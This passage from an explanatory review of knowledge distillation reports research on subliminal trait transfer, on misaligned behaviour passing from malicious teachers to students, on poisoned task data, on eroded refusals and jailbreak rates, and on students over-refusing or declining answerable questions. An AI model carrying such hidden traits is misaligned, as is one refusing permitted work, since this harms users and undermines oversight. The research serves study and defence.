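A model with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Both weights begin at 0, and the teacher's training raises the first, w₁, to 0.1. On some unrelated input the output is w₁ + 3w₂, so the teacher outputs 0.1. A student that takes one gradient step of size 0.1 towards this output ends at w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 0.03. Its output now matches the teacher's, mostly because w₂ changed, but w₁ has also moved a tenth of the way towards the teacher's value. If the student were a different network that computed 3w₂ − w₁ for the same input, the same training step would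 also make its output 0.1, but would move w₁ to −0.01, away from the teacher's value.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the argument holds over a full training run. They used a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, although runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

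On 78% of training steps, the update that improved the student's imitation also pointed towards better digit reading. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But when the researchers removed the overlapping part of each update, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, even though the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

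Experiments with language models depart further from the theorem because most of them use a prompt to give the teacher its trait, which leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state. Fine-tuning then teaches the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the number sequences for training, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Undoing the corresponding change in the student removed more than half of the preference it had acquired. When the vector could not make a model favor a particular animal, the preference for that animal did not transfer either.

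Under this account, prompted teachers are closer to the case the theorem covers, because adding a fixed vector resembles a small change to the network. But the theorem describes plain gradient descent on all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning in language models trained that way. They saw it only when they trained low-rank adapters with an optimizer such as Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately. Other researchers have reported the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

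In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer rises and then falls as the LoRA adapter gets larger, and disappears when training can change every weight. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, this rose to 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter but only 10.3% with rank 512. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outside researchers can't check whether the original results depended on adapters.

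Transfer also depended on using the same surrounding text in training and testing. Removing Qwen's usual system prompt at test time cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. Another student named the wolf 97.9% of the time with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, but less than 1% of the time with Qwen's own prompt.

Calling this transfer an "artifact" may be too dismissive for task-specific students, because developers often train them as adapters, as Wang did for the scheduling agent, and usually deploy them with the same prompt used in training. Full fine-tuning seems safer on this evidence, though Blank and colleagues found that it can still weakly transfer a steering vector.

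### Teachers and students from different models

Whether a specialist model picks up its teacher's traits probably depends most on whether the two share a base model. Liu and colleagues tested all nine teacher-student pairings of three models. Each teacher generated 40,000 number sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 that its own probabilities linked most closely to a preference for owls. The table shows how often the students preferred owls after training.

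| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Before training, the Qwen and Llama models preferred owls about 1% of the time, so teachers from other families had little or no effect on them. Malicious teachers showed the same pattern. A Qwen student trained by a malicious Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time, but no pairing of different models exceeded 0.9%. A shared base didn't guarantee transfer, since the Llama student of a malicious Llama teacher stayed below 1%.

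Blank and colleagues attribute this to models representing the same concept by different internal directions. A vector for loving owls also has incidental effects on which numbers a model writes. These effects differ between models, so another model can't easily use them to recover the preference. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding random noise to the teacher's and student's weights increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This supports the explanation, because the increase would be surprising if the numbers carried the trait through their meaning.

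In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favorite animals without using a teacher model. They trained the models on random numbers and left selected numbers out of the loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so a developer can't rely on a standard list of numbers to filter out.

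Traits can sometimes pass even when the teacher and student come from different model families. Dong and colleagues used a system prompt to give a Qwen teacher one of five identities (Qwen itself, Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral). They then trained Gemma students on the teacher's unrelated output, with all the names removed. For each identity, the student eventually ranked the teacher's assigned identity first. This took 20,000 examples for Qwen and 50,000 or 100,000 for the others, while Liu and colleagues had used 10,000. Animal and plant preferences also passed between families, though more weakly and less consistently.

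Traits may pass between different models more easily when the training material is broader. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which this happened when the teacher answered a wide range of questions instead of continuing number sequences. Liu and colleagues also cite a case in which unsafe behavior passed between model families through filtered records of agents at work. Such material can contain more hints that any model could learn from, so these cases may have a more ordinary explanation than the theorem's mechanism.

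Models in the same family don't necessarily share starting weights. The Llama students that Shirgaonkar and colleagues trained were much smaller than their teacher and had their own weights, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Even so, Dong and colleagues saw transfer increase with more data between two Qwen models of different sizes. Ghita and colleagues' main students began as pruned copies of their teacher, which puts them much closer to the conditions for subliminal learning, although pruning probably makes the starting weights match less closely.

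### How more teacher data affects transfer

Dong and colleagues found that more teacher data, which developers normally expect to make a better student, also makes a hidden trait stronger and more specific. When a student was trained on numbers from the evil teacher, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.7% with 10,000 examples to 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000.

A student trained on little data from a tiger-loving teacher might prefer lions instead. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference rose most for the teacher's favorite with only 2 of the 16 animals tested. With 40,000 examples, it did so with 14. To check whether longer training explained this, the researchers fixed the total at 60,000 training rows and varied how many were distinct. The trait was still stronger with more distinct examples than with a small set repeated.

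A safety test on a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears in the final student. The NVIDIA study used 500,000 headlines, far more data than these experiments used, though headlines constrain the teacher's answers much more than requests for arbitrary numbers do.

### Limiting the drift

Liu and colleagues explain the accumulation by giving each training example a score, which they call its preference gap:

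G = log P(reply | trait prompt) − average of log P(reply | neutral prompt)

If a list of numbers has a probability of 0.0012 under the owl prompt and 0.0010 under the neutral prompts, its gap is about 0.18. Some lists have negative gaps, but the average gap over everything the biased teacher writes can't be negative, because it equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's distributions with the trait prompt and with the neutral prompts. The data therefore leans towards the trait overall, even if the trait can't be detected in any single list.

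An example's gap correlated only weakly, between 0.05 and 0.27, with how far training on that example alone moved the student. The researchers then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85, because many small effects in roughly the same direction had added up.

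Their remedy is to measure this drift with a fixed set of test prompts during training and add a penalty when it leaves a narrow band. In Qwen, this cut misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points in the preference runs. A more general penalty, which keeps all of the student's outputs close to the original model's, reduced misaligned answers in Qwen by the same amount but lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

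However, the developer has to know which trait to measure. The penalty can suppress a suspected tendency to mislead, but might do nothing about a tendency nobody thought to test for. General methods don't require this knowledge, but they can fail. Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training, which keeps the student close to its starting point early in training and then loosens that constraint. It delayed transfer in their digit network but lowered final accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

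### Knowledge leaked by soft targets

Soft targets can also pass on specific facts that are missing from the student's training inputs. Hinton and colleagues' student learned about the digit 3 this way, but it could use similarities between digits. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) removed that possibility by giving random points random labels from three classes. No pattern connected the points to the labels, so the teacher could only memorize the labels.

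The student then trained on 60% of the points. With labels alone, it classified about 30% of the remaining points correctly, which is roughly chance. With the teacher's soft targets, it classified about 50% correctly, though neither those points nor their labels had appeared in its training.

A linear classifier with two classes shows how this is possible. The teacher's logit for a point is a sum of the point's coordinates, weighted by the teacher's d weights. The teacher's probability reveals the logit, so each soft target gives the student one equation in the d unknown weights. With d linearly independent points, the student can solve for every weight and reproduce all the teacher's answers, including memorized ones that were not in its training data. A bare label reveals only the logit's sign. In this linear case, the student's starting weights don't matter, so using a different base model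 would not stop the leak.

Temperature affects how much of what the teacher memorized passes to the student. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do on a clock. At T = 10, students with enough soft targets recovered all the held-out sums that the teacher had memorized. At T = 0.1, where soft targets are nearly bare labels, the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher. The student either failed on the held-out sums or learned the rule independently.

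### How far this reaches a classifier trained on bare labels

Labels alone can carry a hidden preference under favorable conditions. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge model with a preference for a particular animal then chose the best and worst, and the student was trained on these choices, each of which conveyed one bit. For cats and lions, this training moved the student's preference towards the judge's animal, and reversing the labels moved it away, but the effect was weak for pandas.

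This setup was close to the best case for transfer. The judge and student were copies of the same Qwen model, and the judge ranked each sequence by how much more probable the cat prompt made it, so each one-bit label carried as much information about the preference as it could. Magistrali and colleagues left tests with different models as judge and student to future work. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through a judge's scores during reinforcement learning.

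Limiting a teacher to a short list of answers does not by itself stop a trait from passing to the student. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that one-digit numbers carried more of a trait than three-digit numbers, the opposite of what they expected. They suggest that a smaller set of answers concentrates the signal. But a teacher writing random digits can choose any digit each time, whereas a headline usually has one correct label, which leaves far less room for a hidden preference to affect it. In the earlier headline example, the teacher gave "acquisition" a logit of 8 and "partnership" a logit of 4. A trait that shifted these by a few tenths would slightly change the soft targets but not the label. A shift that small would change the label only for headlines on the border between two classes.

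A classifier trained only on labels from a teacher in a different model family seems unlikely to acquire an unrelated trait such as malice. The difference in family weakens transfer, the labels carry little of the teacher's output distribution, and a student that can output only labels has no way to express malice. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested these conditions together. The inference would be weaker for a student trained on the teacher's reasoning, and weaker still for a pruned copy of the teacher.

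Bias in the task itself, such as labeling one company's lawsuits as routine news, passes to the student much more easily, because the student learns it directly from the labels, whatever weights it started with. This is not subliminal learning, so using bare labels or a different model family would not prevent it. A developer could check for this bias by swapping company names in the test headlines and seeing whether the labels change.

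## What happens to refusals and other safeguards

Distillation often removes refusals and other safeguards, which developers usually want to keep. If the student starts from a chat model, that model's developers have usually trained it to refuse harmful requests. If it starts from a base model without such training, it can learn refusals only from the teacher's outputs.

### Why refusals get lost

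Task data rarely contain refusals. A teacher that labels headlines or solves arithmetic problems has nothing to refuse, so its student isn't trained on any refusals. Some safeguards also sit outside the teacher's weights, and the student doesn't inherit them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, reports an unsafe-answer rate of around 10% with an external risk-control system and more than 20% without it.

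A student that already refuses harmful requests can stop doing so after task training, because the training changes the weights that produce refusals and the loss doesn't penalize this. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that training on even harmless task data can remove a model's safety behavior, and that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A small change in how a model begins its answers could therefore undo a refusal. Weakened refusals may also pass subliminally from teacher to student, which *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) investigates.

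A student may also learn what a refusal looks like without learning when to refuse. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) added questions about social stereotypes to the training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter student. These questions gave too little information to tell which of two people they described, so the correct answer was "unknown". Rath then gave the student ordinary science questions with "cannot be determined" as an extra option. Every science question had an answer, but the student chose the extra option 63% to 95% of the time, depending on how many of the added examples it had seen. The original model chose it 14% of the time. Pairing each unanswerable question in the training data with a similar answerable one did not teach the student when to decline.

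Stock refusal phrases in training data seem to encourage models to refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful with models whose training data also included an explicit refusal sentence. The second group refused more requests that only sounded harmful, even when the refusal sentence was worded in 15 different ways.

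### Distillation on harmless instructions

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small chat models that already refused many harmful requests. They distilled each from a larger model in the same family, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. They trained low-rank adapters on the small models, giving equal weight to the teacher's soft targets and the reference answers.

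The researchers trained each student both with and without its chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. They tested every student with the template, as a deployed assistant would use it. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests from two test sets.

| Student | Test set | Before distillation | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
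|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a chat model associates refusing with the chat template's markers, and that training on chat-formatted examples that contain no refusals weakens this association. Students trained with the template also improved more at following instructions than students trained without it, so a developer who drops the template loses some of the benefit of distillation.

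Training without the template may also protect the student only when prompts use the template. When the researchers repeated SORRY-Bench without it, the students trained this way complied much more often than the original models: 50.6% against 35.2% for Llama, 41.0% against 19.9% for Gemma and 57.7% against 44.9% for Qwen. Results on HarmBench were more mixed. Anyone who runs the weights can choose the format, so this matters most for openly released models.

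The researchers also measured the average difference between each student's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. Training without the template barely changed the direction of this difference (its cosine similarity to the original was 0.97 to 0.99), while training with it changed the direction much more (0.53 to 0.75). But a student can keep nearly the same direction and still refuse fewer harmful requests. The Llama student distilled without the template had a similarity of 0.97, yet it complied with more than twice as many HarmBench requests as before.

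Much of this damage comes from fine-tuning in general. When the researchers trained the students on the reference answers with the template but no teacher, compliance usually rose too. Distillation was clearly worse on HarmBench for Llama (39.8% against 22.5%) and Gemma (19.6% against 13.3%). In the other four comparisons, the two methods were within about 2 points of each other.

Rath made a similar comparison using the questions about stereotypes. After distillation, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student guessed on 10% to 15% of the questions it had previously declined to answer, compared with 6% to 10% after fine-tuning on human-written answers to the same prompts. Rath also found that small losses of refusals can be noise. When one unmodified model answered the same questions twice, up to 27% of its refusals in one run became stereotyped answers in the other, although the rate was below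 1% for the models that refused most reliably.

### Distilling a safer teacher's refusals

An obvious remedy is to train the student on refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three students on these responses and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

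| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's was small enough to be due to chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using adapters also raised its rate, to 19.8%, so the adapters were not the cause.

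Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations. First, a student might learn to engage with sensitive subjects without learning the judgment involved. About a third of the teacher's responses were "boundary" cases, which discussed such a subject carefully or steered a role-play in a safe direction instead of simply refusing. Second, distillation might magnify the teacher's occasional failures. Third, narrow training might overwrite the student's earlier safety training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The students' scores on grade-school mathematics also fell by 5 to 8 percentage points.

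The evidence best supports the explanation based on boundary cases. With those cases removed from the training data, the Llama and Qwen students became safer than before distillation, and Gemma's loss of safety shrank by more than half. Mathematics scores stayed low even then, so forgetting alone probably doesn't explain the loss of safety. But the filtered dataset was smaller, which may account for some of the improvement. The idea that students magnify a teacher's failures rests mainly on the teacher's 3.1% failure rate and earlier research on bias.

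Some of the students' original safety came from their inability to give usable answers. Before training, 87% of the Qwen student's responses in Swahili were unintelligible or irrelevant. The training data contained no Swahili, but training still reduced this share by about 10%, and unsafe answers increased correspondingly.

Refusals can also be difficult to distill when the model reasons in writing before answering. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on R1's safe responses still often complied with harmful requests. The researchers attributed this to risky patterns in the reasoning before the answer, such as no awareness of danger. Removing every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

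### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025, DeepSeek published six models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts, but DeepSeek documented no safety training for the distilled models.

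*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest R1 student with Llama 3.3 70B, the chat model it started from. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on a broad set of harmful requests, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on a test of misusing tools that run code. The student's unsafe answers also tended to be more detailed and useful. But jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, succeeded slightly less often against the student (74.6% of the time) than against the original model (82.1%). The student also fully refused 4.4% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for the original, a difference of only about five prompts. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models and ranked the R1 students among the three least safe families.

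Tests in Chinese gave more favorable results. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared all six students with the chat versions of the models they came from. Four students were worse at recognizing risky content and two were better. Averaged over the six pairs, the refusal rate on risky questions fell only from 60.7% to 59.4%, and the share of harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. However, the students offered responsible guidance less often.

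These comparisons may not measure what distillation removed. Several of the students started from base models, which had not had the chat versions' safety training, according to Li and colleagues and the paper on where reasoning models refuse. For those students, the Chinese study compares two ways of further training the same base model. The 70-billion-parameter student started from a chat model, so the results from Zhou and colleagues are better evidence that distillation weakened existing safeguards.

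The losses were at least partly reversible. Researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom, who ran the Chinese tests, fine-tuned the R1 models on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. The refusal rate for risky questions rose by about 18 percentage points, and reasoning did not decline markedly.

### Preserving and restoring refusals

Guo and colleagues studied a more severe case, in which a supplier hides harmful examples in a company's task data. The resulting specialist performs its task but also answers dangerous requests. To repair it, they distilled it from two teachers of the same size. The student learned to match the probabilities of the original, safe model on harmful prompts and those of the compromised specialist on task prompts. Liu and colleagues similarly used two teachers to restore general ability in medical and role-play models.

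The hidden examples had raised compliance with harmful prompts to 60% to 65% in specialists that wrote database queries. Repair in each model's usual chat format cut compliance to about 2% for Llama 2, 7% to 11% for Qwen and 5% to 6% for Gemma, with little change in task accuracy. But when the repair used a bare format and the harmful examples had used another, the task accuracy of one Gemma specialist fell from 70.6% to 46.3%. The method also requires a safe earlier version of the student, which a student trained from random weights doesn't have.

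Restored refusals can disappear again when someone fine-tunes the model for another task. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make them last by using a teacher that had learned safe behavior during pretraining. An ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from this teacher through on-policy distillation. Other students received ordinary safety training or learned from text the teacher had generated.

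All the students initially complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmless arithmetic problems, compliance rose to 5.2% in the on-policy student, 14.2% in the one with ordinary safety training and 15.5% in the one trained on teacher-written text. A safety test before the arithmetic training would have missed most of this difference. The on-policy student's advantage was smaller in Llama students, which came from a different model family than the teacher, and it disappeared when at least 20% of the later training data was harmful.

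On-policy distillation can also avoid passing on a teacher's excessive refusals. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly every harmless instruction, but its students did not learn to over-refuse.

Another approach teaches the student to reason about safety rules. A teacher receives a prompt and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and a response. Developers remove the policy from the prompt, filter out harmful responses and train the student on the rest. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave safer responses but did not consistently produce safer students.

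The students' remaining failures were partly due to chance. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had led to an unsafe answer got mostly safe ones. The unsafe answers were closer to what the student's original model would have written, which suggests that the new reasoning had not fully replaced the old behavior. Choosing the answer whose internal representation least resembled the original model's cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets. It also lowered scores by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. Generating eight answers also loses much of the saving from using a small model.

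### Students with a fixed set of outputs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns students that write free text. Losing refusals mostly doesn't matter for a student that can output only labels, such as the headline classifier.

Some fixed-output students are safeguards. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes small models distilled from Llama Guard, a family of models that flag harmful prompts. The best student had a macro F1 score of 0.529 on ordinary prompts, compared with 0.556 for the larger teacher. Another student wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, while the two teachers wrongly flagged 4.8% and 11.5%. Such a student doesn't need to refuse anything, but if it misses a harmful request, that request can reach another model.

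Losing refusals can still matter when a model's permitted outputs include declining to answer. Rath gives the example of language models that fill in clinical registries from patients' records, choosing from a set list of values or declining when unsure. If distillation makes such a model guess more often, false entries get into the registry. If it makes the model decline unnecessarily, the registry omits information that was in the records.

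## How students cope with unfamiliar inputs

A student that can only pick from a fixed list can still pick the wrong item, and it does so more often when its inputs differ from its training data. Some difference is almost unavoidable. For example, a company might train a headline classifier on last year's business news, then run it on next year's news or on a feed from a new supplier. Researchers call inputs from a different source, or of a different kind, out-of-distribution. They usually study the problem by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another for the same task.

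### Shortcuts

One cause of failure is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on most of its training examples but isn't the rule its developers wanted. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for such rules in models trained on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. Among training pairs whose second sentence uses only words from the first, the second sentence follows in 2,158 and doesn't in 261. A model that relies on this pattern will wrongly conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

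McCoy and his co-authors built a test called HANS to detect this shortcut and two related ones. The shortcuts give the right answer for only half of its 30,000 pairs, so a model that always follows them scores 50%, the same as guessing. All four models they tested, including BERT, did well on ordinary MNLI questions, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

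A student that classifies headlines could fail in the same way. If it has learned that "acquires" signals a corporate acquisition, it may give that label to a story about a museum acquiring a painting.

### Standard students on new data

In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) tested distilled students on four language tasks. Some students came from DeBERTa, a family of models similar to BERT, and others from Qwen2.5. The Qwen student had about 0.5 billion parameters and its teacher 1.5 billion. The table gives results for students trained with ordinary soft targets. For question answering, F1 measures how many words the student's answer shares with the correct one.

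| Task | Test data | DeBERTa student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (accuracy) | MNLI (familiar) | 82.02% | 81.88% |
| | Image captions | 78.26% | 78.25% |
| | HANS | 52.34% | 51.69% |
| Question answering (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (familiar) | 70.64 | 75.48 |
| | News articles | 39.47 | 16.43 |
| | Google searches | 28.23 | 40.89 |
| Finding names (F1) | CoNLL-2003 (familiar) | 92.18 | 68.30 |
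| | OntoNotes | 78.99 | 54.90 |
| | WNUT-17 | 47.84 | 27.48 |
| Sentiment (accuracy) | Film reviews (familiar) | 92.73% | 93.46% |
| | Business reviews | 91.39% | 84.69% |
| | Product reviews | 87.29% | 74.57% |

How much a student loses on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the task. The DeBERTa student lost more than 42 points when it moved from familiar questions to ones people had typed into Google, but only 1.34 points when it moved from film reviews to business reviews. Words such as "wonderful" and "awful" mean much the same in both kinds of review, but the position and wording of an answer vary a lot between collections of questions.

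Kannangara and Dutta suggest that sentiment analysis and name finding are inherently less sensitive to context, but their results only partly support this. The Qwen student lost almost 19 points on product reviews, and its scores there varied widely between training runs. Both students did badly at finding names in WNUT-17, a collection of noisy text written by internet users.

These drops don't show how much robustness the students lost in distillation, because the teachers might have done worse on the new data too. Kannangara and Dutta write that the gap between teacher and student grows on unfamiliar data, but neither their paper nor its appendix gives the teachers' scores. The main text and appendix also give different sizes for the DeBERTa model used as the teacher.

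### Training on paraphrases

To address this, Kannangara and Dutta rewrite each training example in several ways that keep the correct answer the same. GPT-4.1-mini wrote most of these variants. For example, "The film was absolutely wonderful" became "The film was not disappointing at all", and another praised a product instead of a film. If the teacher's answer changes between variants, the teacher was probably relying on something superficial, so the student should imitate it less on that example.

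The method compares the teacher's answers to every pair of variants and averages the disagreement, D. The example then gets the weight

w = exp(−D / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weight falls. Suppose a question has six versions, and the teacher gives the same answer to five of them and an unrelated answer to the sixth. Five of the 15 pairs disagree, so D is 1/3 and, with τ = 1, the weight is about 0.72. The weight affects only the part of the loss that makes the student match the teacher. The correct labels keep their full influence.

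The researchers also trained students on the same paraphrases, weighted equally, to separate the effect of the weights from that of the extra text.

| Student | Test data | Ordinary distillation | Paraphrases, equal weights | Paraphrases, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | HANS | 52.34% | 60.95% | 61.45% |
| | News questions | 39.47 | 54.35 | 55.11 |
| | Google searches | 28.23 | 51.93 | 52.06 |
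| | SQuAD 2.0 (familiar) | 70.64 | 51.50 | 51.40 |
| Qwen | HANS | 51.69% | 52.79% | 54.95% |
| | News questions | 16.43 | 19.53 | 20.34 |
| | Google searches | 40.89 | 57.12 | 57.25 |
| | SQuAD 2.0 (familiar) | 75.48 | 47.96 | 48.84 |

The weighted method had the best average score on 15 of the 16 unfamiliar tests, but most of the large gains came from the paraphrases. Weighting added an average of 1.6 points, which makes sense because the weights were mild. By one standard measure, they were equivalent to discarding at most 5% of the examples.

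The gains came with losses of 19 points for DeBERTa and 27 for Qwen on the original question-answering data. The students trained with equal weights lost about as much, so the paraphrases must be responsible. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the rewritten examples made the training data less like the original test.

The paraphrases may also have made the students decline to answer less often. Some SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer in the passage, and the student should decline them. A student that declines less often would lose points on those questions and gain points on any test where nearly every question has an answer. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether this happened. If it did, some of the apparent gain in robustness comes from declining less often.

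More training data also helped. With the weighted method, going from 5,000 to 50,000 original examples raised the DeBERTa student's HANS score from 52% to 68%, while its score on familiar pairs rose by only 4 points.

### Comparing students with their teachers

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) reports scores for the teacher, BERT, and for two distilled versions, DistilBERT and MiniLM. The distilled models had 66 million parameters each, compared with BERT's 109 million. They learned from BERT on general text, and the researchers then fine-tuned all three models on each task.

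| Model | MNLI (familiar) | HANS | Fact checking (familiar) | Fact checking without the usual shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 86.2% | 58.9% |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% | 84.5% | 51.9% |
| MiniLM | 83.1% | 51.4% | 84.2% | 53.4% |
| Small model without distillation | 81.6% | 52.2% | 85.8% | 54.7% |

The students scored within 2 points of their teacher on familiar sentence pairs, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed their drop of more than 8 points on HANS. That drop was equal to nearly all of BERT's modest advantage over guessing.

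Du and colleagues concluded that compression played a significant role in the loss of robustness. However, the small model trained without a teacher did about as badly on HANS, so size may explain most of the loss. Either way, distillation did not pass on what robustness BERT had.

Pruning had a similar effect. Removing 60% of BERT's weights lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points on familiar pairs and 7 points on HANS. With heavier pruning, accuracy fell faster on hard examples than on ones that a shortcut could solve. This is a concern for the headline students that Ghita and colleagues made by pruning, because their steady scores came from synthetic headlines.

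Du and colleagues reduced the problem by softening the teacher's probabilities on easy examples, which taught the student to be less certain about them. This raised MiniLM's HANS score to 57.8% without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

A student might fail to inherit its teacher's robustness because it doesn't copy the teacher very closely. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distinguished a student's fidelity, or how often it agrees with its teacher, from its accuracy on new examples. A very small student network with plenty of handwritten characters to train on agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. With larger networks and photographs of 100 kinds of objects, the best agreement was about 86%, for a student trained to copy the combined output of five networks. Agreement was also low when the teacher and student were the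 same size, so a lack of capacity could not explain it.

The main obstacle was optimization, or finding weights that minimize the loss. In one experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% only when the student's starting weights were a mixture containing at least 37.5% of the teacher's finished weights. Giving the student the teacher's starting weights did not measurably change agreement, although sharing starting weights matters a great deal for subliminal learning.

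Later studies differ on how closely a student's performance is tied to its agreement with its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance. A good score on the task is therefore poor evidence that a student will behave like its teacher on other inputs.

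### A more robust student in speech recognition

Distillation doesn't always reduce robustness much. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (*Distil-Whisper*, 2023) made a student from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into text. They copied the whole encoder and froze it, but kept only the first and last of the decoder's 32 layers. This halved the number of parameters and made the model 5.8 times faster.

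The student was trained on Whisper's transcripts of about 21,000 hours of English speech from ten settings, including telephone calls, audiobooks and parliamentary debates. Transcripts that differed too much from human ones were discarded. The student was then tested on collections it had not trained on. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

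| Unfamiliar recordings | Whisper | Distil-Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Short, average of four collections | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| Long, average of four collections | 11.7% | 11.6% |

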